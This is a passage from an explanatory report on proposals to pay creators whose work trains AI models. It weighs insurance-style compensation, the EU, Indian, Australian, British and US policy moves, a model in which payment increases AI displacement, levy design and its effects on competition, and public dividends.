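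The result depends on strong assumptions. In the model, negotiation is impossible, everybody learns each creator's loss after the AI appears, and the developer pays in full. Brinsa points out that real creators would have to prove their losses. If an expert charged $20,000, the novelist would be better off not claiming her $15,000. Gans concedes that claims are expensive and that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". Novelists could share the cost of an expert, but they would still need to show how much of each person's loss AI caused, and which company's AI caused it.

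Brinsa also worries that a court could rule at any time that training is fair use, while the right to compensation would need an act of Congress. If Congress never acted, creators would have lost their claim over training and gained nothing. The risk is real because Gans has filed a brief in the newspapers' and authors' case against OpenAI, and OpenAI has quoted it among 20 filings that support fair use.

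A study for the European Parliament (2025) rejects the insurance view of copyright. It argues that copyright exists to encourage future work, not to protect income from existing work, and cites evidence that creators produce less after learning that developers trained on their work. Gans could reply that insuring future books encourages people to write them. The two approaches differ more over existing work, which payment can no longer encourage.

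### Official proposals by December 2026

The European Parliament voted for new rules on 10 March 2026, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The vote doesn't create a law, because only the European Commission can propose one.

Kochetkov (2026) reports in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* that the Parliament's rapporteur, the member in charge of drafting the text, suggested in an explanatory statement that developers pay 5 to 7 percent of their global turnover. For Anthropic, that would be $3.4 billion to $4.8 billion a year. The suggestion is not the position of the Parliament, which opposes a flat-rate global licence that would let developers train on everything for a set payment.

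The European Commission ran a consultation from 29 September to 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Its questionnaire, *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright environment*, has sections on licensing for AI and on AI imitations of performers. The consultation doesn't commit the Commission to proposing a levy, and the Parliament and the member states' governments would have to agree to any levy it proposed.

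In a non-binding working paper of December 2025, India's industry department proposed a mandatory payment linked to AI companies' revenue. Collecting societies would distribute the money to registered rightholders. Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons* criticises the plan for ignoring everyone else who maintains shared information, such as Wikipedia's editors. The registration requirement would also exclude most forum posters.

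In Australia, a parliamentary committee has backed payment for creators whose work trains AI, though its support doesn't change the law. A large law firm is also exploring a class action. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, thinks neither the committee nor the firm has answered the hard question yet.

The most concrete scheme in Britain is voluntary. Kochetkov reports that the Copyright Licensing Agency is working with bodies that represent authors and publishers to develop a collective licence for AI training. The government's impact assessment has considered creators' bargaining power. The academic paper *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026) supports a compulsory levy, but this is not government policy.

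The US Copyright Office would rather let licensing markets develop before the government steps in. Two bills in Congress, the TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act, would help copyright owners find out whether developers had used their work, but wouldn't set a payment. The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI on fair use.

### When payment increases displacement

A payment scheme can raise creators' incomes but also lose them customers. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show how in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, which models a website, similar to a stock-photo library, that sells two creators' work alongside images from an AI trained on that work. Both creators receive a percentage of their own sales, and the paper examines what happens if the site also has to share its AI revenue with them.

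The table applies the model to the values Luo and colleagues use in their illustrations, including a 30 percent share for creators. Prices and incomes are in arbitrary units.

| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who buy from the weaker creator | 12.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Customers who buy from the stronger creator | 42.5% | 35% | 7.5% |
| Customers who buy from the AI | 0% | 60% | 92.5% |
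| Price of creators' work | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Weaker creator's income | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| Stronger creator's income | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.090 |

Without a payment, the site has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough to cover her costs, or she will leave and take her training data with her. If the site pays her a share of its AI revenue, that is enough to keep her, and the site no longer needs anyone to buy her pictures. It then raises the price of human work and sells more AI images. The weaker creator loses all her customers, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before, but her income rises to about 15 times what it was.

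Customers are worse off because human work costs more. The site's profit also falls by about 9 percent in this example, so the site would not choose to pay creators. The creators' gains outweigh these losses, partly because AI images match customers' tastes more closely in the model. If writing good prompts took enough effort, some customers would go back to buying from the weaker creator.

The result depends on creators being able to withdraw their data. That is realistic for a library whose licences expire, but not for text that developers have already copied from the web. Most developers also don't run the shop that sells a novelist's books, so they can't raise the books' price. The model is therefore of little use for judging a general levy. It does show that protecting creators' incomes and protecting their work can be different aims. Someone who became a photographer to take pictures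 for clients might not be happy living on royalties from a machine that had replaced her.

### Who would gain most

Kandpal and Raffel object that compulsory payment might leave only the richest companies able to train models. This objection applies most strongly to requiring individual permission, because making a million deals costs a small company as much as a large one. Exclusive deals make the problem worse, and Macpherson and Tumadóttir complain that powerful technology companies are using them to keep data from others.

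Paperwork requirements can also strengthen the largest companies, even when nobody has to pay. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes this argument in Techdirt's *ai training* archive about a Californian bill that would require developers to list the copyrighted works they used. He thinks the records needed to comply often don't exist.

A percentage levy is easier on small developers. At 5 percent, a company with $50 million of revenue would owe $2.5 million, while Anthropic would owe $3.4 billion. A legislature could also exempt revenue below a certain amount. The levy would still be hard on companies with thin margins, taking a third of the profit at a 15 percent margin and all of it at a 5 percent margin. Developers might pass the cost on to users, raising a $20 subscription to about $21. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists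 uncertainty about who finally bears a tax among the main difficulties with taxing AI.

Letting developers train on creators' work without paying doesn't guarantee competition either, because the largest developers also have the most computing power. The price of chips may therefore affect their lead more than payments to creators would.

Another objection is that publishers would keep the money. In *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, Rijo (2026) reports on research that found that training fees under the EU's present rules go to rightholders, who aren't necessarily the authors. Past private deals support this, and a levy that followed copyright ownership would have the same result.

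Open Future's plan would partly protect creators from losing their payments to publishers. Creators couldn't waive their claims to payment, so a publisher couldn't make an author sign them away, and part of the fund would be reserved for authors and performers. If a book earned $3,400 from the levy and the law reserved half for the author, the author would get $1,700 regardless of the contract. A publisher that expected this might recover some of the money by offering a smaller advance, but that wouldn't affect authors who had already signed.

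### Repaying everyone

If much of a model's value comes from inherited knowledge, as Simon and others would argue, the public also has a claim. Faivre and Cen describe several American proposals to pay the public. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. OpenAI has revived its chief executive Sam Altman's older idea for an American Equity Fund, which would share the gains from owning AI.

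A public dividend avoids having to decide who is eligible, but each person would receive little. The same $3.4 billion would give each of about 340 million Americans $10 a year. Dividing it among everyone in the world, including the programmer in Lagos, would give each person about 40 cents.

An article in Lawfare argues that general welfare programs would help displaced artists better than copyright, because copyright helps only some people, makes only some people pay, and restricts useful work in a way that a basic income doesn't. This is a good argument about poverty, since a translator who has lost half her commissions needs help whether or not anybody trained a model on her translations. But it doesn't address the claim of creators who think a particular company owes them something for using their work, just as unemployment benefit doesn't settle a claim for unpaid wages.

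Some proposals would support shared information instead of individuals. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) favours a levy for a general fund to sustain open information, without giving anyone a right to payment. Wikipedia's editors might prefer this to receiving $3.40 each. Open Future's *Beyond AI and copyright*, an earlier version of its levy proposal, also proposed spending some of the money on public AI systems.

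Developers could also compensate people by releasing models that anyone can download and adapt, which would be in keeping with the principle of fair play. They wouldn't need a list of contributors to do this. Open Future's levy would encourage such releases by exempting models released under open-source licences until somebody sells access to them.

An open model is most useful to people who have the skills and computers to run it, so a programmer may get a good deal. An illustrator would get a free image generator, but her former clients could use the same generator instead of hiring her.
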